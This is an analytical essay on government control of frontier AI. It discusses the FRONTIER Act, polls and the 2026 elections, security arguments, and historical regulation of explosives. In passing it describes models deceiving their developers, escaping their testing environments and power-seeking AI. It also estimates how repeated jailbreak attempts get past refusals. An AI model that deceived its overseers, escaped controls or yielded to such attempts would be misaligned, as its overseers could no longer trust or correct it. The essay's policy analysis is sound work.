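Under the bill, Anthropic could have demanded a hearing and seen the information behind the order, and the secretary would have had to show adequate evidence for it. Congress would have received a copy within three days. But courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds unless it became final. An 18-day suspension like the one in June could therefore begin and end before a judge looked at the evidence.

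The bill also has a gap. Its procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who gave a different reason, such as use by a foreign military's intelligence service, could still try to rely on export law. The June letter cited laws aimed at that kind of use. To close the gap, Congress would have to amend the export law, as Beier and MacCarthy recommend.

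### Violations inside a company

Officials can see a public release immediately, but they can't see when a developer skips a test, conceals an incident or uses a dangerous model in-house. If the chance of detection is close to zero, Becker's condition fails however large the fine. A power over internal use, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, therefore depends on officials having a way to detect violations.

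One method is to make developers report warning signs, so that officials hear about near misses as well as disasters. The bill lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and only one requires actual harm. The others are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), loss of control, and certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, interprets loss of control as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment.

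But a developer might prefer to stay silent. The fine for breaking the reporting rules is up to $1 million per violation per day, so hiding one incident for a year could cost $365 million. If only one in ten hidden incidents were discovered, the expected fine would be $36.5 million. A company preparing to sell shares might well expect to lose more than that from the publicity.

Outside inspectors can raise the odds of detection. The bill would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, to retain a licensed independent verification organisation. This private assessor could see unredacted records at any time and would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. For the $50 billion company, raising detection from 50 to 90 per cent would deter as much as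 raising the maximum fine from 3 to 5.4 per cent of turnover. Training a frontier model also takes many employees, any of whom might report a violation if the law protects them.

At home, a government can also get a search warrant, question witnesses under oath and prosecute people who lie, powers that treaty inspectors lack abroad. A company could still conceal what it is doing, but many employees would have to take a personal legal risk for its benefit.

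### Developers and data centres that move

A developer could not easily escape strict rules by moving its headquarters, because a state can apply its laws to any company that does business in its territory. The EU AI Act covers any developer that puts a model on the European market, including those based in California. An emergency order suspending a model under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and would normally extend to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs.

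A developer can move its data centres abroad more easily than the whole company, since it can build the next one in another country and run it from home. To counter this, Sanders's data-centre bill would restrict exports of important AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. That could be effective while American companies design most of the leading chips, but it would also shut out allies that had not yet passed such laws and give other countries a reason to develop their own chips.

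Developers can also stay where they are and withdraw from the regulated market. In 2024 Meta cited unpredictable regulation when it chose not to release new Llama models that could process images in the EU. Withdrawal protects people in that market when a product mainly endangers its own users. It protects them much less from a model that helps with cyberattacks, because someone in another country can use the model to attack a European hospital.

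Models with published weights are the hardest to control, because anyone can copy them and run them on their own machines. *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which published a model's weights in January 2025. A suspension order could stop the developer from distributing such a model further but could not retrieve the existing copies, so a state that wants to keep a dangerous model from spreading this way has to act before its weights are published.

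## The democratic claim to decide

A government that can stop a frontier model may still lack the right to do so. The democratic claim is that decisions about frontier AI belong to the public, even if a company would make them well.

### Being affected, endangered and ruled

The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in *After the Revolution?* (1970) that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. Supporters of government leadership can extend this principle to companies. A frontier developer's choices affect the jobs and safety of millions of people, but only its owners, staff and customers have any influence over those choices. On this principle, the decision has to pass to a body in which everyone affected has a say, and an elected government is the closest existing body to that.

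Being affected by a decision isn't enough on its own to give someone a say in it, as the philosopher Robert Nozick showed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to the same woman, her choice will affect all of them deeply, but none of them gets a vote. She has a right to decide about her own life, but a developer has no such right over the safety of strangers. The principle therefore works better if it covers only interests that people are entitled to have protected. A start-up that loses customers to a better model has no claim to vote on that model's release, while a hospital patient who depends on the power grid has a much better claim.

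A separate argument starts from the right not to be exposed to risk by others, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). Taken strictly, this right would forbid driving, so he allows a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Most people accept danger from other drivers, benefit from road transport, and live under traffic laws that their representatives made.

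The risks of frontier AI are less reciprocal. A release with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone would kill an expected 340,000 Americans, and almost none of the country's 340 million people could impose a similar risk on the developer. The developer cannot ask them all for consent, and requiring unanimity would give each of them a veto. Legislation is the usual substitute, as it is for nuclear power stations, but it is imperfect because a majority accepts the risk for a minority that would have refused it. The argument also covers only grave dangers, so it leaves decisions about most releases to developers.

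The third argument is about who has the right to hold power. In *Power and AI*, the philosopher Seth Lazar separates this question from what power is used for and how its holders exercise it. A developer could pursue good ends by fair procedures and still have no right to its power. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) helps explain why. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel and the slave could do nothing about it. Similarly, people who depend on a chief executive's good judgement have no remedy if it fails. The public had no part in the OpenAI board's decision to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, or in the decision to bring him back within a week, after staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return.

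This argument would apply even to a perfectly safe AI system if it gave one company control over what people could read or buy. But breaking up the company might solve that problem without any official reviewing its models. Developers could also consult the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. A company can learn what people want from such exercises, but it remains free to ignore the results.

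### Dahl on experts and nuclear weapons

Dahl's *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) deals with a similar problem. American officials and specialists had settled much of the country's nuclear strategy with hardly any public debate, and few citizens understood the strategy. Dahl called this guardianship, Plato's idea that people with superior knowledge should rule.

Defenders of guardianship must show that the guardians know better both what will happen and what is worth risking. Dahl accepted that specialists know more of the facts. But someone who understands missiles has no special insight into how many civilian deaths a policy of deterrence should be allowed to risk. The forecasts were also so uncertain that specialists disagreed about them. Even guardians who did know best might serve their own interests, and nobody would be able to stop them.

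An engineer at Anthropic may be the best person to estimate whether a new model could escape its controls. But technical expertise can't settle whether faster medical research justifies a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the engineer's employer profits if the answer is yes. Dahl's criticism applies to governments too, since many of the guardians he described worked for an elected government. Moving a decision from a company to a government department therefore makes it democratic only if voters can control the department.

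### What OpenAI concedes

Developers accept much of this in principle. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law dated 2 June, states that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules for frontier AI, and that no single company should decide the pace of progress. It recommends that Congress require annual independent audits and reports of serious incidents. It also recommends that Congress require a government evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once the federal testing centre CAISI has enough expertise.

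The blueprint leaves the release decision with the developer. CAISI's role would be to evaluate models and recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI found that a model could help make a biological weapon and recommended a delay, OpenAI could still release the model, as long as it published the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. OpenAI's reasons are partly practical, since a new institution has to build skill before it takes on more duties, and the company wants several sources of expertise instead of one gatekeeper.

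Congress could democratically choose this arrangement, and a later Congress could end it. That would satisfy some of the demand for accountability, but the arrangement would not be government leadership, because no official could stop a release. The blueprint also asks Congress to override state laws on the same risks, which would prevent voters in California or New York from choosing stricter ones. Anthropic has conceded more by accepting that government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

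### What people tell pollsters

Americans have told several pollsters that they want stricter rules. The table compares surveys by the Pew Research Center, by Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project, and by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter regulation.

| Survey | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 5,410 US adults, August 2024, published in April 2025 | Is the greater worry that government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
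| Gallup | 3,128 US adults, April and May 2025 | Should government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or put speed first? | 80% keep the rules, 9% put speed first |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September and October 2025 | When, if ever, should developers build superhuman AI? | 64% only once it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

More recent figures support this. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote after the November 2026 elections that 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. He does not name the poll, so its wording is hard to check.

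None of these questions was about whether an official should be able to stop a release. Gallup also combined AI safety with data security, so some people may have been thinking mainly of their personal data. People can also support rules without trusting those who would enforce them. In Pew's survey, 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. In Gallup's, 72 per cent wanted independent experts to run safety tests. The polls are good evidence that most Americans do not want to leave the matter to developers, but weaker evidence for any particular alternative.

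### The November 2026 elections

Voters seemed to give a more forceful answer on 3 November 2026. The polling firm SSRS (2026) ran a joint voter survey for the Associated Press and the main television networks, replacing their two rival surveys. It reached about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Crowell & Moring report that 56 per cent called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, the figure politicians have quoted most.

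CBS News, one of the networks behind the survey, describes the item as "AI data centers", meaning the buildings, in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Someone worried about electricity bills could give the same answer as someone worried about extinction. The item also measured whether an issue mattered, not whether it mattered most. In an NBC poll in October, only 3 per cent of voters named AI data centres as the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Most voters in the November survey chose the economy or the state of democracy.

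Local ballots gave a clearer result on a narrower subject. Accounts of the total differ. The fullest count, from the election encyclopaedia Ballotpedia, is in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), which reports that 40 of the 41 local measures on 3 November went against data centres. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed them and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. Six earlier measures in 2026 had also all gone against data centres.

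Only 20 of the measures that passed were bans, partial bans or temporary moratoriums, so some reports overstated the result when they described 40 approved restrictions. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding. The vote was also concentrated in Ohio, where, by Ballotpedia's breakdown, voters passed 15 restrictions and defeated six measures that favoured data centres. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) also counts 21 results in Ohio, but describes them all as restrictions that passed.

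These measures dealt with land and electricity. According to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), many applied only above a set power demand, typically 25 megawatts. Others concerned the size of buildings or residents' say over projects. A town that bans a data centre does not restrict what OpenAI may train in another state.

The best evidence on people's motives comes from an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, which its researchers describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). They found that 65 per cent opposed data centres in their own community, and asked people to explain why in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28 per cent of answers, quality of life in 15 per cent and utility costs in 10 per cent. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its industry.

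Voters' attitudes to AI and to local data centres are still connected. CBS News found that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good. These voters opposed local data centres, while people hopeful about AI were more open to them. So the November results show that the public is wary of AI, but they are not a mandate for government control of frontier models.

The elections did change who can legislate. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that Democrats hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Wiblin's figure of at least 250 House seats is consistent with theirs. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so on Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

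### Voters who know little about AI

Few voters could explain how a developer tests a model, and they have little reason to learn. The political scientist Andrew Gelman, the statistician Nate Silver and the economist Aaron Edlin estimated that an American had on average a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If better AI policy were worth $10,000 to a voter, the expected personal gain from an informed vote would be:

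$10,000 ÷ 60,000,000 ≈ $0.00017

That is about a sixtieth of a cent, far less than an hour of reading is worth to most people.

Voters' ignorance might do little harm if their mistakes cancelled out. If 10 per cent of voters understood an issue and the rest voted at random, the better policy would win with 55 per cent. But the economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that mistakes usually lean one way. If 60 per cent of the uninformed voters preferred the worse policy, the better one would lose with 46 per cent. Caplan's evidence comes from economics, where he found that voters underestimate the benefits of markets, distrust foreigners, want to preserve jobs for their own sake and are too pessimistic. On AI, voters who distrust foreigners could support a reckless race with China, and pessimistic voters could support banning useful systems.

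Jason Brennan goes further in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that citizens have a right to competent political decisions, much as a defendant has a right not to be convicted by a jury that ignored the evidence. He is willing to consider giving better-informed people more votes.

This is a serious problem for anyone who expects voters to make good AI policy. It is less damaging to the three arguments for public authority, which require voters to choose and remove the people who decide, an easier task than evaluating a model. Brennan's principle doesn't favour developers either. A jury whose members would profit from an acquittal is unfit however well they know the evidence, and developers profit from releases. If competence is the test, an independent scientific agency would have a better claim than a chief executive.

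Ignorance also does not seem to explain why the public wants more regulation, though experts and the public could both be wrong. When Pew put the same question to about 1,000 AI experts, 56 per cent worried that government would not go far enough, almost the same share as among the public.

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl proposed giving ordinary people more knowledge through a "minipopulus" of about a thousand citizens, chosen by lot, who would study one issue for perhaps a year and then announce their choices. A minipopulus on AI could hear from developers and their critics and advise Congress on how much risk to accept. Unlike ordinary voters, each member would have real influence and therefore a reason to learn about the issue.

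### Decisions that voters never see

Even in a democracy, officials and judges make most regulatory decisions. The NSA's classified process for choosing which models to test and the unexplained June letter to Anthropic are two examples. Unelected federal judges have also gained influence since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), because they no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

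If voters see so little of this, government leadership may seem only to replace one set of guardians with another. Dahl replied that delegating a decision is different from giving up control of it. A patient leaves an operation to the surgeon but can refuse it or choose another surgeon. Congress can delegate decisions about models in the same way if it sets the standard, receives reports and can take the power back.

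By that test, the FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure has a much stronger democratic claim than the June letter, because it requires published orders and reports to Congress. Some secrecy would remain, because publishing the details of a dangerous capability could help attackers. Elected representatives can examine the evidence on voters' behalf, but voters then have to trust people they cannot fully check.

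### When an elected president refuses safeguards

The claim that elected leaders should decide has the awkward consequence that they are entitled to decide against safeguards even when unelected AI executives urge caution. On 14 September 2026, after Amodei and several other AI executives had called for a slower pace, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that emergency legislation would lose the race to China.

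His victory does not show that voters wanted this policy, because they chose between candidates and could not vote on each policy separately. Suppose 80 of 100 voters want safety rules, but 35 of those 80 care more about prices and vote for a candidate who rejects the rules. If the 20 voters who oppose the rules also vote for that candidate, the candidate wins 55 to 45. MacCleery (2026), in *America’s AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, also blames industry money for the gap between what the public wants and what the law provides.

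As president, Trump still had the authority to decline to propose AI safeguards and to veto a bill containing them, whatever voters thought about AI. Congress, which is also elected, can override a veto if enough members agree. Under the democratic argument, elected representatives have the right to decide whether or not they choose caution, and even if they decide badly.

The democratic claim to decide has two limits. First, official silence is weak permission. If Congress debated the danger and passed a law allowing releases up to a stated level of risk, a developer could reasonably say it had public authorisation, but a president's social media post does not settle whether the public has agreed. Second, voters correct bad decisions by removing whoever made them, which works only if they survive to vote again. The 2028 election could not remedy a 2027 catastrophe that killed the voters.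 This is a reason for constitutional limits on how much irreversible risk any government may accept, just as constitutions stop majorities from voting away basic rights.

### People without a vote

An American decision about a frontier model can affect people everywhere, but Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population. If everyone affected should have a say, the US government cannot claim to speak for the other 96 per cent. In June it cut off foreign access to two models without consulting the users affected.

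A company's board represents even fewer people, so this objection does not restore the case for letting developers decide. But it limits the authority that one elected government can claim. The European Union can decide what developers sell in Europe with the authority of its own voters. When a risk crosses borders regardless of where a company sells its model, governments should reach agreements with each other, or at least consult other countries before accepting the risk on their behalf.

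Future people cannot vote, and extinction would prevent them from existing. Some governments have tried to represent them. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations, who advises public bodies and can review their decisions but cannot overrule them. A similar office could make a government explain the long-term risks of an AI release. The office would have to guess what future people want, but it could be fairly confident that they would object to a catastrophe.

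### States that are not democracies

The Chinese government can stop an AI service, but it cannot claim the authority that comes from being removable, because citizens cannot vote it out. They have no more formal control over the officials who set AI policy than over the executives of DeepSeek. In *The China Model* (2015), the political theorist Daniel Bell defends such a system, arguing that selecting leaders by examinations and by their record in lower office can produce more capable rulers than elections do. Even if he is right, he is defending guardianship, which leaves citizens without a remedy when capable rulers serve themselves.

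Chinese rules may still protect people. If regulators in Beijing stop a model that would have helped someone attack a hospital, the patients are safer whether or not they chose the regulators. Unpriced harm, the race between developers and the need for enforceable rules are reasons for China to control its developers that do not depend on elections. Democracies also have good reason to negotiate with Beijing about frontier AI, because only Beijing can make Chinese developers keep an agreement.

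## What national security adds to the case

Any government, elected or not, can want control of frontier AI for the sake of security. The security case combines four arguments: frontier models can help attack critical systems, foreign states can steal them, governments hold intelligence that companies lack, and no private body should control something comparable to a weapon of war. People often treat these as one argument, although they support very different powers, from warning a company to taking it over.

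### Models that can attack critical systems

Hospitals, banks and power grids run on software with flaws that nobody has found yet. If a model can find such flaws faster than the people who run these systems can repair them, its users can do damage that once took a team of specialists. The state is responsible for defending hospitals, banks and power grids, so it has a reason to decide who gets the model and when.

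The best public evidence concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI assessed under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model counts as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the classification on 1 September, the first at this level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

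Two days later, OpenAI released the model broadly but kept its most advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. The attacker would still face separate filters and monitoring.

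OpenAI set the threshold, ran the assessment, judged its own safeguards sufficient and chose the release date. It may have judged well, but other developers can set different thresholds. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's revised safety policy no longer refers to cyber operations, which the old policy had listed for assessment.

This argument supports an official threshold for all developers, independent tests, and the power to delay or restrict a release until its safeguards are good enough. It doesn't support a permanent ban, because defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws. Officials would also need to look beyond the most advanced capabilities. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes real cases of misuse and finds that AI already helps attackers work faster and more widely with fewer resources.

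### Weights that a state could steal

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, so restricting its release achieves little if a foreign intelligence service can steal the weights from the developer's servers.

In 2024 RAND defined five levels of security for AI model weights. Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers' security may not stop sophisticated attackers, although they found no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, since a skilled thief may leave no trace. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter, puts frontier developers at about level 3. This is an outsider's estimate, but it is consistent with what Anthropic has been willing to promise.

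| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Where developers stand |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Roughly the current level, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap* |
| 4 | Standard operations by capable states | Anthropic recommends it for the whole industry but does not commit to it alone |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | "Currently not possible", in RAND's 2024 assessment |

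When Anthropic (2026) revised its safety policy in February, it quoted RAND's view that level 5 "will likely require assistance from the national security community". An essay published by the Institute for Progress (IFP) goes further, stating that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a determined attack by a leading state.

Companies also have too little reason to pay for such protection. In IFP's example, a foreign state hides a weakness in an AI system for use in wartime, and the developer loses nothing from it in peacetime. The essay recommends spending tens of billions of dollars on government-owned data centres that companies would help run. Intelligence and military agencies would test important systems every quarter by attacking them as a hostile state might.

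The risk of theft supports binding security standards, with government help to meet them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies report their protections and notify the government of large training runs, and that noncompliant runs stop. These duties would have to cover unreleased models, since models can be stolen before release. But companies could still decide what to build and release, provided they secured it properly.

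Even perfect protection of model weights would leave the research methods used to produce them open to theft. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, report that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a year of progress in methods cuts the computing needed by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, so a rival that stole a year's worth of methods could match the leader with about a third of the computing it would otherwise need. These methods are in documents, conversations and researchers' memories, so the strongest protection would mean restricting where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

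### Intelligence that companies lack

Developers can see suspicious activity on their own servers, but intelligence agencies may know who is behind it and what a foreign government intends. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA say that DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies have copied capabilities from American models by collecting the models' answers on a huge scale. The agencies judge that the Chinese government was probably aware of this. An American developer could detect much of the copying, but would find it hard to establish what officials in Beijing knew.

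Companies also have information that governments lack. Anthropic's report on misuse draws on what the company saw customers do with its models. This argument therefore mostly supports sharing information in both directions, which would not give officials the final say over a model. For example, IFP recommends faster security clearances for key company staff and emergency warnings about planned theft or sabotage.

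The exception is a threat that officials cannot explain without exposing a source. A company might reasonably refuse to withdraw a profitable product over evidence it cannot see, so the government may need the power to act first. A judge or congressional committee with the right clearances should then examine the evidence, because outsiders cannot tell whether a secret order is well-founded or mistaken. The public could not tell which was true of the unexplained directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

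### Something like a weapon in private hands

States do not let companies keep their own missiles, however responsible their executives are. If a model could disable another country's electrical grid, its developer would have similar military power. This argument would apply even if no customer misused the model and no spy stole it.

Astra's classification only partly supports the comparison. It suggests that a company has a tool that can break into well-defended software, but it does not show that the tool could do as much damage as a military attack. Still, OpenAI chooses which outsiders receive the advanced cyber version, much as governments usually decide who can buy arms.

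The state does not need to own an arms manufacturer to control who buys its products. Private companies build fighter aircraft, and governments decide who may buy them. A similar rule for AI would let developers keep building models but require a licence to hold or transfer the unrestricted version of a sufficiently dangerous one. This rule would be harder to apply than arms controls because the same model may also write accounting software and answer medical questions, so restricting the whole model would affect many harmless users.

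The government would also struggle to take over the work itself. Just Security reports that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models in Stanford's AI index for 2022. Most of the expertise is therefore in companies, and a government project would first have to recruit the people it needs.

### Forecasts of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of such a project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He thought no start-up could safely handle what came next. He envisioned an arrangement closer to defence contracting than to confiscation.

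He also wanted the United States to stay well ahead of China. He thought a comfortable lead would let the country slow down for safety work at the critical moment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

By early December 2026 there was still no public sign of such a project, though his deadline had not passed. A congressional advisory commission recommended one in 2024. Washington has instead taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, experimented with taking a share of chip export revenue, and briefly used export law to restrict two models. Kalash counts stakes, subsidies and security vetoes as nationalisation and concludes that it has already begun, though much of what he describes is influence rather than leadership. The government has also let Nvidia sell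 its H200 chips to China under conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the all-out competition Aschenbrenner recommended.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, rejects a crash programme. They expect a rival would see it as a bid for permanent dominance and sabotage it, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Governments would rely on it to deter each other, keep advanced chips and weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and strengthen their own chip industries. Companies would keep developing AI under tighter security.

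For the deterrent to work, each government must be able to see a rival's progress and stop it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either condition holds. AI capabilities are hard to measure, cyberattacks might fail, and neither the United States nor China seems likely to bomb a nuclear power over a programme that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, but by then it might be too late for an orderly response.

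In March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had long thought that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Futurism. He added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. The remark shows that a leading developer does not regard private control as obviously right, but it was not a policy proposal. Three months later, OpenAI's blueprint for federal law left release decisions with developers.

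### Three dangers of a race

The most serious objection to all these plans is that a state that treats AI as a source of military advantage may provoke its rivals into doing the same. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one country arms to feel safer, another sees a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe. In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers of an AI race between the United States and China.

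The United States might lose the competition over advanced AI to China, or the two could stumble into a war. Neither country could reliably measure the other's AI, so both might expect to win a conflict, or one might attack because it feared falling behind. Taiwan adds to the risk of war because it supplies a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute.

The third danger is that neither country would control the winning AI. Racing countries have the same reasons to cut corners on safety as racing companies, and they find it harder to cooperate on research into keeping AI under control. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

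Aschenbrenner's plan would work only if the United States could approach superintelligence without provoking an attack and then chose to slow down. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has declared "global AI dominance" as its goal and shown little concern about controlling superintelligence.

They also doubt that China is racing yet. They see less secrecy and control over technology than in the nuclear arms race, and they think American companies with an interest in lighter regulation have promoted much of the talk of a race. This evidence is mostly public, so it cannot rule out a secret programme. The copying that American agencies describe shows that Chinese companies want to catch up, but a company can copy a leading product without trying to be first to build superintelligence.

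The objection is strongest against a project whose purpose is to get ahead. A government can test models for cyber capabilities and protect their weights without speeding up AI development. Good security might even make it easier to slow down, because a year's lead allows a six-month pause only if China has not already stolen the latest weights.

Some safety work can also help both sides. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No government gains if a rival loses control of its AI, so Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing solutions to that problem too. A security agency used to keeping everything secret might refuse to share them.

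### Secrecy and the reach of "national security"

Officials have good reasons to hide the details of an unrepaired software flaw. But if they classify a whole testing programme, independent researchers cannot check whether the tests work, and voters cannot tell whether officials ignored a warning. This matters for safety as well as democracy, because outsiders find faults that developers miss, as Amazon's researchers did when they found the weakness in Fable 5. A legal duty to publish, like the one suggested earlier for government safety research, could cover testing methods, overall results and the reasons for an order.

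Governments can also use national security to justify a very wide range of policies. In 2018 President Trump cited it to impose tariffs on steel from Canada, a military ally. In AI policy it can support haste as well as caution, and companies can exploit this by exaggerating a foreign threat to win subsidies or escape regulation.

Congress could limit the problem by tying each power to a particular danger. An official who wanted to restrict a model for its cyber capabilities would have to show evidence of them. A power to protect model weights would cover buildings, computers and staff, but not what a chatbot may say about the president. Such limits would give judges something definite to test, though they would not stop every abuse, especially if judges were reluctant to question secret evidence.

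### Planned or improvised intervention

Some supporters of government leadership reply that states will intervene whatever the objections, so the question is whether they do it deliberately or in a hurry. Kalash contrasts public participation that arrives "deliberately and democratically" with participation that results from crisis, coercion and private deals.

American policy in 2026 gives this reply some support. In May the government announced that a task force from several agencies would test frontier models before release, which *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* calls a sharp reversal of its hands-off policy. Executive Order 14409 made the testing voluntary on 2 June, and ten days later the Commerce Department sent the letter that took two models offline. A developer could hardly have planned for these changes. Just Security warns that stronger institutions may come only after a disaster.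 It notes that governments negotiated the International Atomic Energy Agency while the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still being felt.

The prediction that states will intervene does not show that they should. If officials treat a military takeover of AI as inevitable, they may encourage the race that Rendall and colleagues fear. But a government can prepare without committing itself to a takeover. Congress could pass an emergency procedure like the one in the FRONTIER Act now and hope that nobody has to use it. Physical security takes longer to prepare. If an intelligence agency discovered that a foreign state was about to steal a model, officials might within hours find a legal way to order the developer to protect it, but building a data centre able to withstand that state would take years.

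## When states took dangerous technologies out of private hands

Governments have taken charge of dangerous technologies before, sometimes under laws they had prepared for years and sometimes within weeks of an attack. Their control ranged from licensing private factories to a complete state monopoly, and some of these arrangements lasted much longer than others.

### Explosives

In October 1874 a barge carrying five tons of gunpowder blew up on the Regent's Canal in London, killing three people. Private companies made and shipped much of Britain's explosives at the time, and the accident showed that the law was inadequate, according to The National Archives' *Records of the Home Office, Explosives Inspectorate*. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Earl Beauchamp told the House of Lords that the existing Acts covered only gunpowder and similar substances. Several large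 groups of explosives had no rules on manufacture, storage or transport.

The government had earlier work to build on. The minister who introduced the bill said that the subject had come up before the explosion and that most of the bill followed a committee's report. Parliament passed the bill within nine months of the explosion.

Under the UK's *Explosives Act 1875*, companies kept their factories but needed a licence to build new ones. Applicants had to submit a scale plan showing the distances between buildings, the amount of gunpowder in each and the maximum number of workers. The local authority then held a hearing at which residents could object. Anyone who made gunpowder without permission risked a penalty of up to £100 a day, although chemists could make small amounts for experiments.

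The UK Parliament also created inspectors who could enter a factory at any hour. Subject to arbitration, they could order the owner to fix a danger that no written rule covered. Nobody with a financial interest in the trade could serve as an inspector. Factory owners had to report every explosion and fire, and the government had to publish the findings of any investigation.

Explosives accidents killed 66 people in 1913, according to The Colliery Guardian (1914). Only 18 died in manufacture, storage or transport, which the Act controlled, and most of the other 48 died while blasting. Evening Post's *Accidents Avoided* (1923) reported the first year without a death in any factory under the Act, though explosives killed 52 people elsewhere. These figures are consistent with a law that concentrated on a limited number of buildings and mostly left users alone, but they do not prove that inspection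 saved lives, since far more people used explosives than made them.

The system cost little and was perhaps underfunded. By 1913 the inspectors' correspondence had grown by 83 per cent since the government last increased their number, and they had less time for inspections. The Act also exempted the government's own explosives sites.

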